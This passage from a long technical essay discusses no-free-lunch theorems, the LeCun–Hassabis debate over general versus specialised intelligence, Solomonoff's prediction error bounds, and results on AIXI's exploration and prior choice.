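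In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues trained two image networks: GoogLeNet, a small network that does well on small datasets and poorly on large ones, and the larger ViT, which does the reverse. They blended the networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger one. The combination did well on both small and large datasets, which removed the need to choose a network in advance, but this generality required enough computation to train both. They also calculated that a program could choose among 100 million candidate models by testing them on 20,000 held-out examples, and that the chosen model's measured error would, with 99% confidence, be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. The data needed for such a choice grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, although training 100 million models would be impractical.

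### LeCun and Hassabis

The theorem came up in a public argument in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people's sense of themselves as general is an illusion. One of his examples was chess, where computers easily beat humans because humans lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

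Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns. He thinks such a system can still be general, because a general system could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He believes that human brains and large AI models come close to this. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

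Hassabis already concedes most of what the theorem could add to the argument. His claim about learning anything computable remains, but it depends heavily on the word "enough." In the example with eight functions, a learner that sees all three labels knows the function, and the theorem concerns only the guess it makes before then. The ability to represent every solution is useful, but a learner also needs a reason to prefer the right one. A new laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but we can't infer from this how many examples it would need to find the right program for diagnosing a disease.

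Hassabis has also used a narrower definition. A month later, Kahn (2026) quotes him in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* as defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the highest levels of creativity. Such a system is general but not universal. LeCun's point about chess shows that humans are far from universal, but Hassabis had not claimed that they were universal. It does little to show that a system with the full range of human capabilities is impossible or useless.

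### Whether the theorem favours specialists

LeCun and three co-authors then developed the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing the two terms and say that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They argue that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel general because they cannot see what they are missing. In their view, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only relative to other humans, who are bad at it as a species.

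They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could have strong ability across all computable environments. In support, they cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no single general-purpose method works best for every problem. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem*, a 2019 blog post, criticises this kind of summary and argues that the result people usually cite shows only that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions.

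The complaint is fair in this case. Under equal weights, the specialist's average is no better than the generalist's. A protein-folding program does well on proteins because its assumptions fit proteins, and the theorem doesn't establish whether some broader assumption would fit proteins and laundry equally well. A different no-free-lunch theorem comes closer to what Goldfeder and colleagues need. As Goldblum and colleagues describe it, for every learner there is a task on which it will probably do badly although another learner does perfectly. This rules out a learner that masters every task, but a learner doesn't have to master every task to have a high universal intelligence score, because the score is an average. AIXI is infeasible because it is incomputable, not because of either theorem.

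Goldfeder and colleagues restate their argument in terms of finite energy. If an agent divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so an agent that concentrates on a finite set of tasks should do better. This does not follow from the no-free-lunch theorem, which counts mistakes or tests and sets no limit on computation. The argument also assumes that each task needs its own share of the energy. A child who has learned to add on paper can work out infinitely many different sums without learning each one separately.

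The budget argument works best against an agent that must prepare for every task in advance. An agent that waits to see its task can devote all its memory and computing time to it. Universal intelligence also weights environments unevenly. If the weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten environments would have 99.9% of the total, and an agent could do well by concentrating on those. But the real world might not be among the ten, which is the original objection to universal intelligence. The part of the budget argument that still holds is that memory and computing time used on tasks nobody will ever set are not available for the others. This is often important, but how much it matters depends on how much the tasks have in common.

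Negative transfer occurs when a network trained on several tasks does worse on one of them than if it had learned that task alone. This can happen because the tasks compete for the network's capacity or pull its parameters in opposite directions. Researchers have measured negative transfer in controlled experiments, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that joint training can also help when tasks share structure. Neither outcome follows from the theorem; which one occurs depends on the tasks and the network.

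They expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at proteins than a specialist like AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, unless it specialises internally, for example by sending each query to a dedicated part of the network. This exception is a large concession, because Legg and Hutter identify an agent with its policy, so a protein model and a laundry model behind a switch make up one agent. If the switch always picks the right model, that agent does each job exactly as well as the specialist, though it needs the memory and training time of both.

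They also draw a comparison with biology, citing ecologists who hold that a generalist organism has traits suited to various habitats but never the ideal combination for any one of them. The same reply weakens this comparison, because a computer can load a different program but an insect cannot change its mouthparts when it lands on a different plant.

Their argument is more careful where it separates expert knowledge from focus. They expect engineers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein-folding system as computing power grows, but they think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. This is a reasonable prediction, and engineers can test it by building a protein-only system and a more general one with the same resources.

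Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. The researchers would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues defend specialisation, yet their proposal is remarkably broad. It describes a general agent that turns itself into whatever specialist the situation requires. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to this proposal just as it applies to universal intelligence. If all tasks are weighted equally, no learner picks up new skills faster than any other overall, so the measure is meaningful only once somebody has specified which tasks count and how much. Goldfeder and colleagues limit it to tasks with "utility". They leave that word undefined and consider its exact definition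 largely irrelevant to their argument, but the theorem implies that the definition matters a great deal.

They also say that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability. This seems mistaken, because slow learners score lower on universal intelligence. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so comparing an untrained AIXI with a trained language model would be unfair. A fair comparison would either set AIXI against the method that trained the model or let AIXI see the same training data first.

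### Weighting environments towards ours

The disagreement is now about how much weight to give each environment. Nobody involved thinks they all matter equally. The universal prior is one way to weight them unequally, and researchers have proposed several others that give more weight to environments like ours.

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested measuring "pragmatic general intelligence", which averages an agent's success over the environments and goals that matter in practice, weighted by their importance. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, relate his idea to a version of Legg and Hutter's formula that adds up rewards over a restricted set of environments, such as tasks at which humans excel. They chose games, which run quickly and interest many people, but admitted that any such restriction introduces a bias and makes the test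 less general. Also in 2011, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed deriving the weights from evolution. This would give environments full of other evolved agents much more weight than they get under the universal prior, which gives complex environments less weight.

François Chollet's 2019 definition, as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, its amount of experience and the difficulty of generalising. Chollet wanted to benchmark progress against human intelligence and acknowledged that humans are general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues regard their definition as closest to his, except for the human benchmark and the word "general".

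Changing the weights can change which agent has the higher average. In the toy case with environments A, B and C, suppose C, the real one, has a share w of the total weight. The generalist then averages 0.8 − 0.1w and the specialist 0.2 + 0.8w, so the specialist does better when w is more than two thirds. But only a designer who already had evidence that C was real would have grounds for giving it that much weight.

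Genewein and colleagues accept that a more specialised method, such as a large neural network with standard training, may beat AIXI on a fixed benchmark. But as the benchmark broadens towards the full set of computable environments, AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually, provided that it has seen the same training data. This guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of AIXI, and it leaves open how broad the benchmark has to be. A benchmark of every task that people have ever cared about might still be too narrow, so LeCun could accept the guarantee and still recommend specialists for all human purposes.

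They also consider limiting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". A hard limit would give every other environment a weight of zero, which would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, while a soft limit would only make those environments less likely. The difference matters because enough evidence can overcome a theory's tiny initial weight, but not a weight of zero. For example, a hard limit to environments that seemed physically reasonable in 1890 would permanently exclude quantum mechanics.

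Genewein and colleagues add that restricting the environments means making strong further assumptions, at least implicitly. They are right, but this is a weaker objection than it seems, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that everyone has to assume something. An assumption should be judged by the evidence for it. We have excellent evidence that objects persist and that the laws of physics stay the same from day to day, and an agent that has to discover such things for itself gains only protection against our being wrong about them.

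They also mention the softer option of changing the reference machine. If the machine has the known laws of physics built in as a routine, programs for worlds like ours no longer need to include those laws. If the laws take 8,000 bits to specify, the weight of every such world rises by a factor of up to 2^8,000 relative to worlds that don't use them. Every other computable world keeps a weight above zero, so the agent can still discover that the built-in physics is wrong.

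It would be hard to write down everything we know about the world in this form by hand. Genewein and colleagues suggest that it may be better to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it. The predictor would then learn from the data which environments are common in our world, so nobody would have to specify the weights.

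## Theorems on prediction: how much extra data breadth requires

A learner that only predicts, like a weather forecaster, runs no failed trials and cannot fall into a trap. Leaving computation aside, the only disadvantage of breadth is therefore that the learner may need more data. Ray Solomonoff, who first proposed predicting with the universal prior, proved in 1978 that the amount of extra data has a fixed upper limit.

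### The dominance bound

The proof scores each forecast by its loss, log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what then happened. The loss is zero if p = 1, one bit if p = 1/2 and three bits if p = 1/8. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so losses add, and the total loss is log₂(1/P), where P is the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence. Excess loss is this total minus the total loss of an informed predictor, which is given the true environment from the start.

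The universal predictor averages over every computable environment ν, using the weights of the universal prior. It gives the sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

One term of this sum belongs to the true environment, μ. None of the other terms is negative, so dropping them all can only make the sum smaller:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls this property dominance. Taking logarithms turns it into a statement about losses:

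loss of the universal predictor ≤ loss of the informed predictor + K(μ)

Suppose the true environment has a complexity of 500 bits. If the informed predictor loses 1,000 bits over a year of data, the universal predictor loses at most 1,500. If the informed predictor loses a million bits over a much longer period, the universal predictor loses at most 1,000,500. The extra loss is at most 500 bits for every possible sequence of any length, not just on average.

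### Wrong guesses in a deterministic world

In a deterministic world, the same inequality limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose for simplicity that every hypothesis makes definite predictions and the predictor always guesses the symbol backed by the most weight. When it guesses wrong, the hypotheses that predicted the actual symbol had at most half of the remaining weight. All the others are refuted, so at least half of that weight is lost.

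For example, suppose "always 0" has weight 1/2, "0 and 1 in turn" has 1/4, and "one 0, then 1s forever", which is the true hypothesis, has 1/8. All three predict the first 0. The predictor then guesses 0 again, is wrong, and drops "always 0", which reduces the total weight from 7/8 to 3/8. On the third symbol it makes its second and last mistake, guessing 0 because the alternating hypothesis outweighs the true one.

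After m mistakes, at most 2^(−m) of the weight is left. The true environment's predictions are never wrong, so its weight of 2^(−K(μ)) always remains. Therefore m cannot exceed K(μ), and the predictor makes at most 500 errors in a deterministic environment of 500 bits, however long it runs.

This answers a commenter in the 2010 LessWrong discussion, who pointed out that good long-run performance is no use if the first Graham's number of guesses are bad (Graham's number is far too large to write out in digits). In a deterministic world, the universal predictor could make that many mistakes only if the shortest program for the world were at least that long.

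No other method could improve on the limit by much. Some worlds produce 500 coin tosses and then repeat them forever, and nearly all of these worlds have a complexity of around 500 bits or slightly more. Without advance knowledge of the tosses, any predictor will get about 250 of the first 500 wrong on average, so the universal predictor's limit is only about twice the unavoidable number of errors.

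Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, explain why richer observations do not improve the guarantee. A symbol with 256 possible values can carry eight bits, but this does not cut the guaranteed limit on errors to an eighth, because the environment may only ever use two of the values. Each observation then reveals at most one bit.

### Noisy worlds

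When the environment is partly random, even the informed predictor makes mistakes, and the universal predictor has to learn the right probabilities. Solomonoff's theorem limits the expected sum, over all time, of the squared gaps between the universal predictor's probabilities and the true ones. If the observations are "rain" or "no rain" and the environment takes 500 bits to describe, the limit is about 173. A forecast that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the sum, so the limit allows about 17,300 such forecasts, or 47 years of daily ones. This is a worst case, but it shows that a finite limit can still be too large to be reassuring.

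Someone who acts on the forecasts cares about the cost of bad decisions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a bound for any problem where each decision costs between 0 and 1. If L is the informed predictor's expected total cost, the universal predictor's extra cost is at most

2k + 2√(L · k), where k = K(μ) · ln 2

For a 500-bit environment, k is about 347. The figures in the table are for a loss of 1 per wrong decision and an informed predictor that is wrong 10% of the time.

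| Number of decisions | Informed predictor's errors | Most extra errors for the universal predictor | Extra errors per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 1,900 | 19% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | about 12,500 | 1.2% |
| 100 million | 10 million | about 118,000 | 0.12% |

The excess loss in bits stays below 500 throughout, but the limit on extra errors grows with the square root of the informed predictor's errors, partly because a tiny mistake in a probability can reverse a close decision. As a share of all decisions, the extra errors still shrink towards zero. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that the ratio between the two predictors' error counts approaches 1. Breadth therefore adds relatively few errors for a system that makes millions of similar predictions, but the theorem guarantees little for one that makes a few thousand.

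### A specialist with 1,024 environments

The derivation works for any list of hypotheses whose weights add up to at most 1, so it also applies to specialists. A specialist that covers only 1,024 environments, all weighted equally, gives each a weight of 1/1,024, or 2^(−10). If the true environment is among them, the specialist's excess loss is at most 10 bits, and in a deterministic world it makes at most 10 errors. For a true environment of 500 bits, the universal predictor's limit is 490 bits higher than the specialist's.

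The gap is similar when some mistakes are worse than others. According to *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, a predictor of this type that gave the truth an initial weight w has a total loss of at most 2 ln(1/w) in a deterministic world, if no single mistake adds more than 1 to the loss. This bound is about 14 for the specialist and 693 for the universal predictor. The *Treatise* recommends the smallest set of hypotheses that is sure to contain the truth, because each unnecessary hypothesis takes weight away from the relevant ones.

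A difference of 490 bits is about the information in 61 characters of uncompressed text. Spread over a million observations, it is about 0.0005 bits each, which is hardly noticeable. But a doctor may have only 50 patients' records, each showing whether a treatment worked. Predicting "50%" every time loses only 50 bits on these records, so a guarantee of losing at most 500 extra bits is worthless here, though the specialist's guarantee of at most 10 is still useful.

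However, the specialist has no such guarantee if the truth is not on its list. When all 1,024 hypotheses make definite predictions, the data may refute every one of them, leaving the specialist nothing to predict with. When they give probabilities, the specialist tends to settle on the least bad hypothesis and keeps incurring loss. Suppose that all of them describe independent tosses of a coin, with various biases, while the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, ... The best hypothesis is a fair coin, which loses one bit on every observation. The universal predictor's total loss can't exceed the complexity of "0 and 1 in turn", which is small on any ordinary reference machine. Even if that complexity were 500 bits, the universal predictor would overtake the specialist soon after the 500th observation.

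The gap between the two limits may also be much smaller than 490 bits when the true environment is on the list. If a 60-bit program can generate the list, then 10 more bits can pick out any environment on it. The true environment then has a complexity of about 70 bits, and the universal predictor's limit is about 60 bits above the specialist's.

More generally, the *Treatise* shows that the universal predictor's expected loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's shortest program plus a fixed constant. This holds even if the environment is incomputable. For example, a coin might land heads with a probability that no program can calculate, so none of the universal predictor's hypotheses describes it exactly. A statistician could still use Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads after s heads in n tosses as (s + 1)/(n + 2). The program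 for this rule is very short, so the universal predictor's expected loss is at most slightly higher than the statistician's.

### Mixing the specialist with the universal predictor

Nobody has to choose between the two predictors. Let S(x) be the probability that the specialist gives to a sequence, and define a new predictor that averages the two equally:

ζ(x) = ½ · S(x) + ½ · ξ(x)

By the same argument as before, ζ(x) is at least half of S(x). Halving a probability adds one bit of loss, so the mixture's loss is at most one bit more than the specialist's on any sequence of any length. The same bound holds against the universal predictor. The mixture's excess loss is at most 11 bits if the true environment is among the 1,024, and at most 501 bits if it is another environment of 500 bits.

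A betting example shows why one bit is enough. A person with $100 gives $50 to a gambler who follows the specialist's probabilities and $50 to one who follows the universal predictor's. Each gambler spreads their whole stake over the possible outcomes in proportion to those probabilities, then bets again with only their own returns. If the specialist's gambler would have turned the full $100 into a million dollars, the person ends up with at least half a million. The person always has at least half of what backing the better gambler alone would have earned, and a factor of two in money corresponds to one bit.

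The two weights need not be equal. Someone who trusts the specialist can give it 99% of the weight. The mixture's loss is then at most 0.015 bits more than the specialist's and at most 6.6 bits more than the universal predictor's.

The mixture is still a universal predictor because it includes every computable environment, but half of its weight has moved to the 1,024 that the specialist rates as likely. A predictor can therefore keep its full breadth and do almost as well as a specialist in the specialist's field, provided that someone has already built the specialist.

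This greatly weakens the claim that breadth almost certainly sacrifices performance in the real world, at least for prediction with unlimited computation. There is still a tradeoff, since Hutter proves that improving on the universal predictor in one environment means doing worse in another, as with AIXI. But the loss here can be as small as one bit, in exchange for protection everywhere else. The mixture does have to run both predictors, and one of them is incomputable.

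### When the errors come

The theorem limits the total excess loss but not when it occurs. Chernov and colleagues note that because the predictor is universal, nothing useful can be said about how good it is at any particular moment. Such statements are possible under simpler assumptions. For instance, if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the typical error in the estimated probabilities after n observations is on the order of 1/√n.

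A world can behave simply for a million steps and then change. If the rule for the change takes 400 bits to describe, up to about 400 of the permitted errors may come after the change. A bank's fraud detector could therefore stay within its error limit by performing perfectly for years, yet fail repeatedly in the one week when criminals try a new method. A specialist built to detect the new method would have avoided those errors, but one whose model did not include it would do no better than the universal predictor and might never recover.

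The *Treatise* does bound the probability of an error on a single prediction in a deterministic world. At step n it is at most C · 2^(−K(n)), where C depends on the complexity of the environment and may be enormous. For very simple sequences the bound is nearly exact. After a million 1s in a row, the universal predictor gives a 0 a higher probability than it does after 982,093 of them, because a million is a simpler number and a rule that changes at a simple number is simpler. Both probabilities are tiny, and the *Treatise* defends the higher probability at round numbers as reasonable.

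Uncertain timing also makes it hard to say how long a universal predictor would take to catch up with people. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked how many observations it would need, and suggested that human genomes and cells contain much less than a few gigabytes of what evolution has learned. If a one-gigabyte program could reproduce a newborn's way of learning and predicting, the universal predictor's total loss would exceed the newborn's by at most about 8 billion bits. This bound doesn't tell us how many years catching up would take, because the last of those losses could come arbitrarily late.

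### The choice of reference machine

The limit of K(μ) bits also depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter explain that changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant, so prediction works in the long run with any choice. But the constant can be large. If translating between two machines takes a 10,000-bit program, an environment that takes 500 bits to describe on one machine could take 10,500 on the other, and the limit on errors rises accordingly.

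In the extreme case, somebody could design a machine on which any given string has a complexity of a single bit. The *Treatise* regards such machines as pathological, since the designer would have to know the string beforehand and build it in. It suggests accepting only "natural" machines, which a short program can simulate on an agreed standard machine. But there is no agreed standard, and the *Treatise* counts this among the field's outstanding problems.

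For prediction, the problem is tolerable when data are plentiful, because a learner with a badly chosen machine eventually recovers. An agent that acts may not recover. Mixing in a specialist also helps, because the one-bit guarantee does not depend on K and so holds even if the universal half of the mixture runs on a very badly chosen machine.

### Supplying past observations

In a LessWrong discussion of AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, one commenter objected that a universal agent would do worse in our world. Another participant proposed giving the agent every observation made so far as an easy remedy. The agent would then need to do well only in environments consistent with our history.

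The objector replied that this was possible but not easy. The agent's knowledge consists entirely of expectations about its own future inputs. Human knowledge is not in that form, much of it is implicit, and converting it might be as hard as building the AI. The other participant thought the format hardly mattered, because an unfamiliar one would add only a fixed penalty. People could give the agent the Internet Archive, a huge collection of saved web pages and other media, without any preparation. The objector was not persuaded, because the archive would look to the agent like a long string of characters, with nothing to show which of its inputs they referred to. Working that out seemed nearly as hard as starting with no knowledge.

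A theorem by Chernov and colleagues applies directly to this dispute. After the predictor has seen past data x, its expected excess loss on everything that follows is at most about

K(μ | x) + K(length of x)

K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the true environment given x as input. It is small if the past data contain most of the information about the environment. The second term is minor, at most about 80 bits for a trillion bits of data.

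Their example is a world that shows the same complicated picture over and over. A full-colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels can have a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound allows millions of errors. But any sensible predictor would predict the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Once the predictor has seen the picture, the rest of the program is just an instruction to repeat it, so the new bound limits future errors to a small constant.

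Suppose it takes 8,000 bits to describe the laws of physics and another 2,000 to describe the agent's camera and surroundings. Without the archive, the limit is 10,000 bits. The archive contains the laws, written in English and mathematics. If a 1,000-bit program can find and decode them, the limit drops to about 3,000 bits plus the small term for length. If decoding takes more than 8,000 bits, the archive doesn't help with physics, but the limit is still not much above 10,000. The idea of a fixed penalty is therefore correct for an ideal predictor, and unprepared data can hardly hurt such a predictor.

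The objector was also right that the agent needs some source for the link between text and inputs. The archive could provide part of it, since a long text contains the patterns of its own language and captioned photographs connect words with images. The agent would have to learn only the rest from its own camera.

The objector also argued that many different futures are consistent with our history, so the agent would still have to sacrifice some performance in the real one to do well in the others. The other participant answered that the agent would reserve its best performance for the most likely futures, as people try to do. It would fail in a world where simple explanations were usually wrong, but so would people. The objector conceded this and admitted to having mixed up the standards of comparison. An agent with enough knowledge, in a form that it understood or could quickly learn, would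 draw better inferences than humans.

But the objector maintained that a computable version of AIXI would not benefit from an unprepared archive until people had done much more of the intellectual work. The theorem can't settle this, because it measures only the length of the shortest decoding program, not the time needed to find it. A 1,000-bit program is short, but there are 2^1,000 strings of that length to search. Whether a practical learner can find a good enough substitute is an empirical question, and neural networks trained on raw text provide some of the evidence.

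## Theorems on action: exploration, traps and the choice of prior

Unlike a forecaster, an agent sees only the result of the action it took and has to infer what other actions would have led to. The bounds on prediction depend on events refuting wrong hypotheses, but an agent can keep a wrong hypothesis forever if it never takes the action that would refute it.

### A lock and two doors

Suppose an agent earns nothing until it enters the right n-bit code into a lock, and earns 1 at every step after that. The program for this environment has to contain the code, so it is about n bits longer than a program for the lock alone. For a predictor in a deterministic world, 40 extra bits raise the limit on errors by only 40. But the agent may have to try all 2^40 codes, over a trillion, which would take about 35,000 years at one try per second.

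This doesn't contradict the K(μ) bound on prediction errors. AIXI earns no reward, but after entering each code it predicts that the lock will stay shut, and it is right almost every time.

Most of this loss is not due to the agent's breadth. If the lock gives no hints, a locksmith who doesn't know the code needs just as many tries. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, about 40 tries are enough. The locksmith would listen for clicks from the start, but a universal agent would first have to discover that they mean something. Its breadth causes this delay, which is temporary.

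The universal agent does worse in the second example. An agent can open only one of two doors. In world 1, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to 0 forever. In world 2, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot tell beforehand which world it is in. If it opens the left door with probability p, its expected reward per step is p in world 1 and 1 − p in world 2. These add up to 1, so no agent can expect more than half of the available reward in both worlds. A specialist for world 1 opens the left door and gets all the reward in that world.

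A predictor watching someone else open a door would make at most one mistake before knowing which world it was in. The agent learns the same thing only after going through the door itself, which is too late if the door leads to a trap.

The doors also show that an agent can lose all its reward by mixing a specialist's predictions with universal ones, even though the mixture is guaranteed to predict almost as well as the specialist. Suppose that we live in world 1, and that the specialist gives this world a probability of 60% while the universal predictor gives it 30%. An equal mixture gives it 45%, which loses only about 0.4 bits relative to the specialist. But an agent that acts on the mixture goes through the right-hand door and gets no reward, whereas it would have received the full reward by acting on the specialist's prediction. Giving the specialist more weight would prevent this, but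 that requires knowing that the specialist's predictions are better.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

No agent can do well in every environment from the start, so researchers have used a weaker requirement. An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every one of them, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best that any agent could still get from its current position. An agent that has gone through the wrong door counts as optimal, because none of its remaining actions is better than any other.

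The definition usually discounts future rewards. Under geometric discounting, each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% as much as one received now.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets a weak version of this standard in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) proved that it does not, and extended the result to any agent that plans with a fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Leike and Hutter credit both Orseau's 2010 paper and his *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) with showing that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

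A simplified case shows how an agent can rationally stop exploring too soon. One lever gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A second lever gives nothing at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown step and continue forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gains 5 by finding that the second lever works and loses 0.5 by trying it in vain. A try is worthwhile only if the chance that the lever has started to work is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The agent begins with some probability for every possible starting date. These probabilities have a finite sum, so each failed try leaves a smaller total for the dates still to come. Eventually this total falls below 9%, and the agent never tries the second lever again. If the lever starts to work a thousand steps later, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

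Given its beliefs, the agent is right to stop, and most people would give up on a dead lever much sooner. Genewein and colleagues note that too much exploration can be as suboptimal as too little. Orseau's result still shows that AIXI can fail to learn to act well in some computable worlds, however long it runs.

### Which guarantees are possible

Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent could do better. They considered a strong guarantee, that the gap between the agent and the best policy shrinks to zero, and a weak one, that the gap's average over time does. An agent with only the weak guarantee can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of time they take up shrinks to zero. The table shows their results for the class of all deterministic computable environments.

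| Guarantee | Discounting | Does any agent have it? | Does any computable agent have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Any computable kind | No | No |
| Weak | Geometric | Yes | No |
| Weak | Weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k | No | No |

The argument against the strong guarantee uses two environments. In the first, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must at some point give up long runs of "down", since each one lowers its value. The second environment is identical until then, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never tries such a run, so its value stays at least ¼ below the best possible.

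The result about computable agents has an even shorter proof. If an agent is computable, an environment can run a copy of it and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the agent is about to take. The agent then never receives any reward, although an agent that always chose differently from the copy would receive 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this is a single environment, about as complex as the agent itself, and that the world is usually less adversarial. They are more concerned about environments that contain another learning agent, because the two agents could then try to outgrow each other in complexity without limit.

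With the discounting in the last row, an agent looks further ahead as it ages. At step t, half of the value it attaches to the future lies beyond step 2t. To rule out a hidden reward that would matter to it, the agent would repeatedly have to explore for as long as it has already lived, and this alone would spoil its average.

Under geometric discounting the agent's horizon stays the same length, and occasional exploration is enough. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step n it has a 1 in n chance of starting a burst of random actions about log n steps long. It explores for only about a hundred of its first million steps, but it eventually discovers any error that matters because the bursts keep occurring and getting longer.

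"Eventually" may be a very long time. Suppose that the agent has a steady income and has settled on the theory that a nearby lock never opens. Finding a ten-bit code would take at least a thousand or so random actions, and the agent would need about 10^19 steps to make that many. A locksmith could try all 1,024 codes in an afternoon. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about how such an agent would perform within any period that people care about. The positive result fails without discounting, in the setting where Legg and Hutter instead limit the total reward to 1, but the negative results still hold.

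Some of these impossibility proofs do not apply to agents that toss coins, because an environment cannot predict a toss by running a copy of the agent. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent with the strong guarantee in all computable environments, including probabilistic ones, provided that the agent's horizon is bounded.

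### How a bad prior can paralyse AIXI

AIXI could still be called optimal in two senses. It has the highest universal intelligence, and no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that neither property means much. A predictor with a badly chosen reference machine recovers after a limited number of errors, but they found that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

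Their "indifference prior" applies when AIXI has a finite lifetime of m steps and every action is a 0 or a 1. They design a reference machine on which each program starts with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to the rest of the program. So for each program that rewards a particular sequence of actions, there are equally long programs that reward each of the other sequences. AIXI's expected reward is therefore the same whatever it does. AIXI is still optimal on this machine, but so is an agent that acts at random or does nothing. The construction is rather artificial, since the machine has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to be tailored to AIXI's lifetime. The theorem no longer applies if AIXI lives longer than m steps.

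The "dogmatic prior" is more troubling because it works for an unlimited lifetime. It can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter add a "hell" hypothesis to an ordinary universal prior. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary prior as long as the agent does nothing, but predicts a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. For example, they could give hell a weight of 0.5 and everything in the ordinary prior a combined weight of 0.005.

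While AIXI does nothing, both parts predict its observations equally well, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of hell. Any other action would then be worth at most

0.005 / (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 0.0099

even if it led to the maximum reward under the ordinary prior. As long as AIXI expects to earn more than 0.01 per step by doing nothing, it will do nothing, although a lever beside it may pay 1. A false hypothesis of this kind would not last long in a predictor, because sooner or later it would have to predict something that didn't happen. Here it makes no false predictions about anything that AIXI ever sees.

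Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the dogmatic policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing. AIXI avoids this only if it maximizes just the next reward, because future punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

Requiring a "natural" reference machine, one that a short program can simulate on a standard machine, does not obviously exclude the dogmatic prior. The dogmatic prior's machine meets this requirement if the dogma is simple, and "do nothing" is about as simple as a policy can be. The reverse translation is also short, because with the weights above, programs for the standard machine need at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic prior's machine.

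The second claim is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. This is true, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If two policies choose differently after some history, there is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever after the first policy's choice and 0 forever after any other. The second policy does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good everywhere. Even a policy of doing nothing is Pareto optimal, because such an environment exists for each policy it is compared with. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore rejects Pareto optimality as a useful standard.

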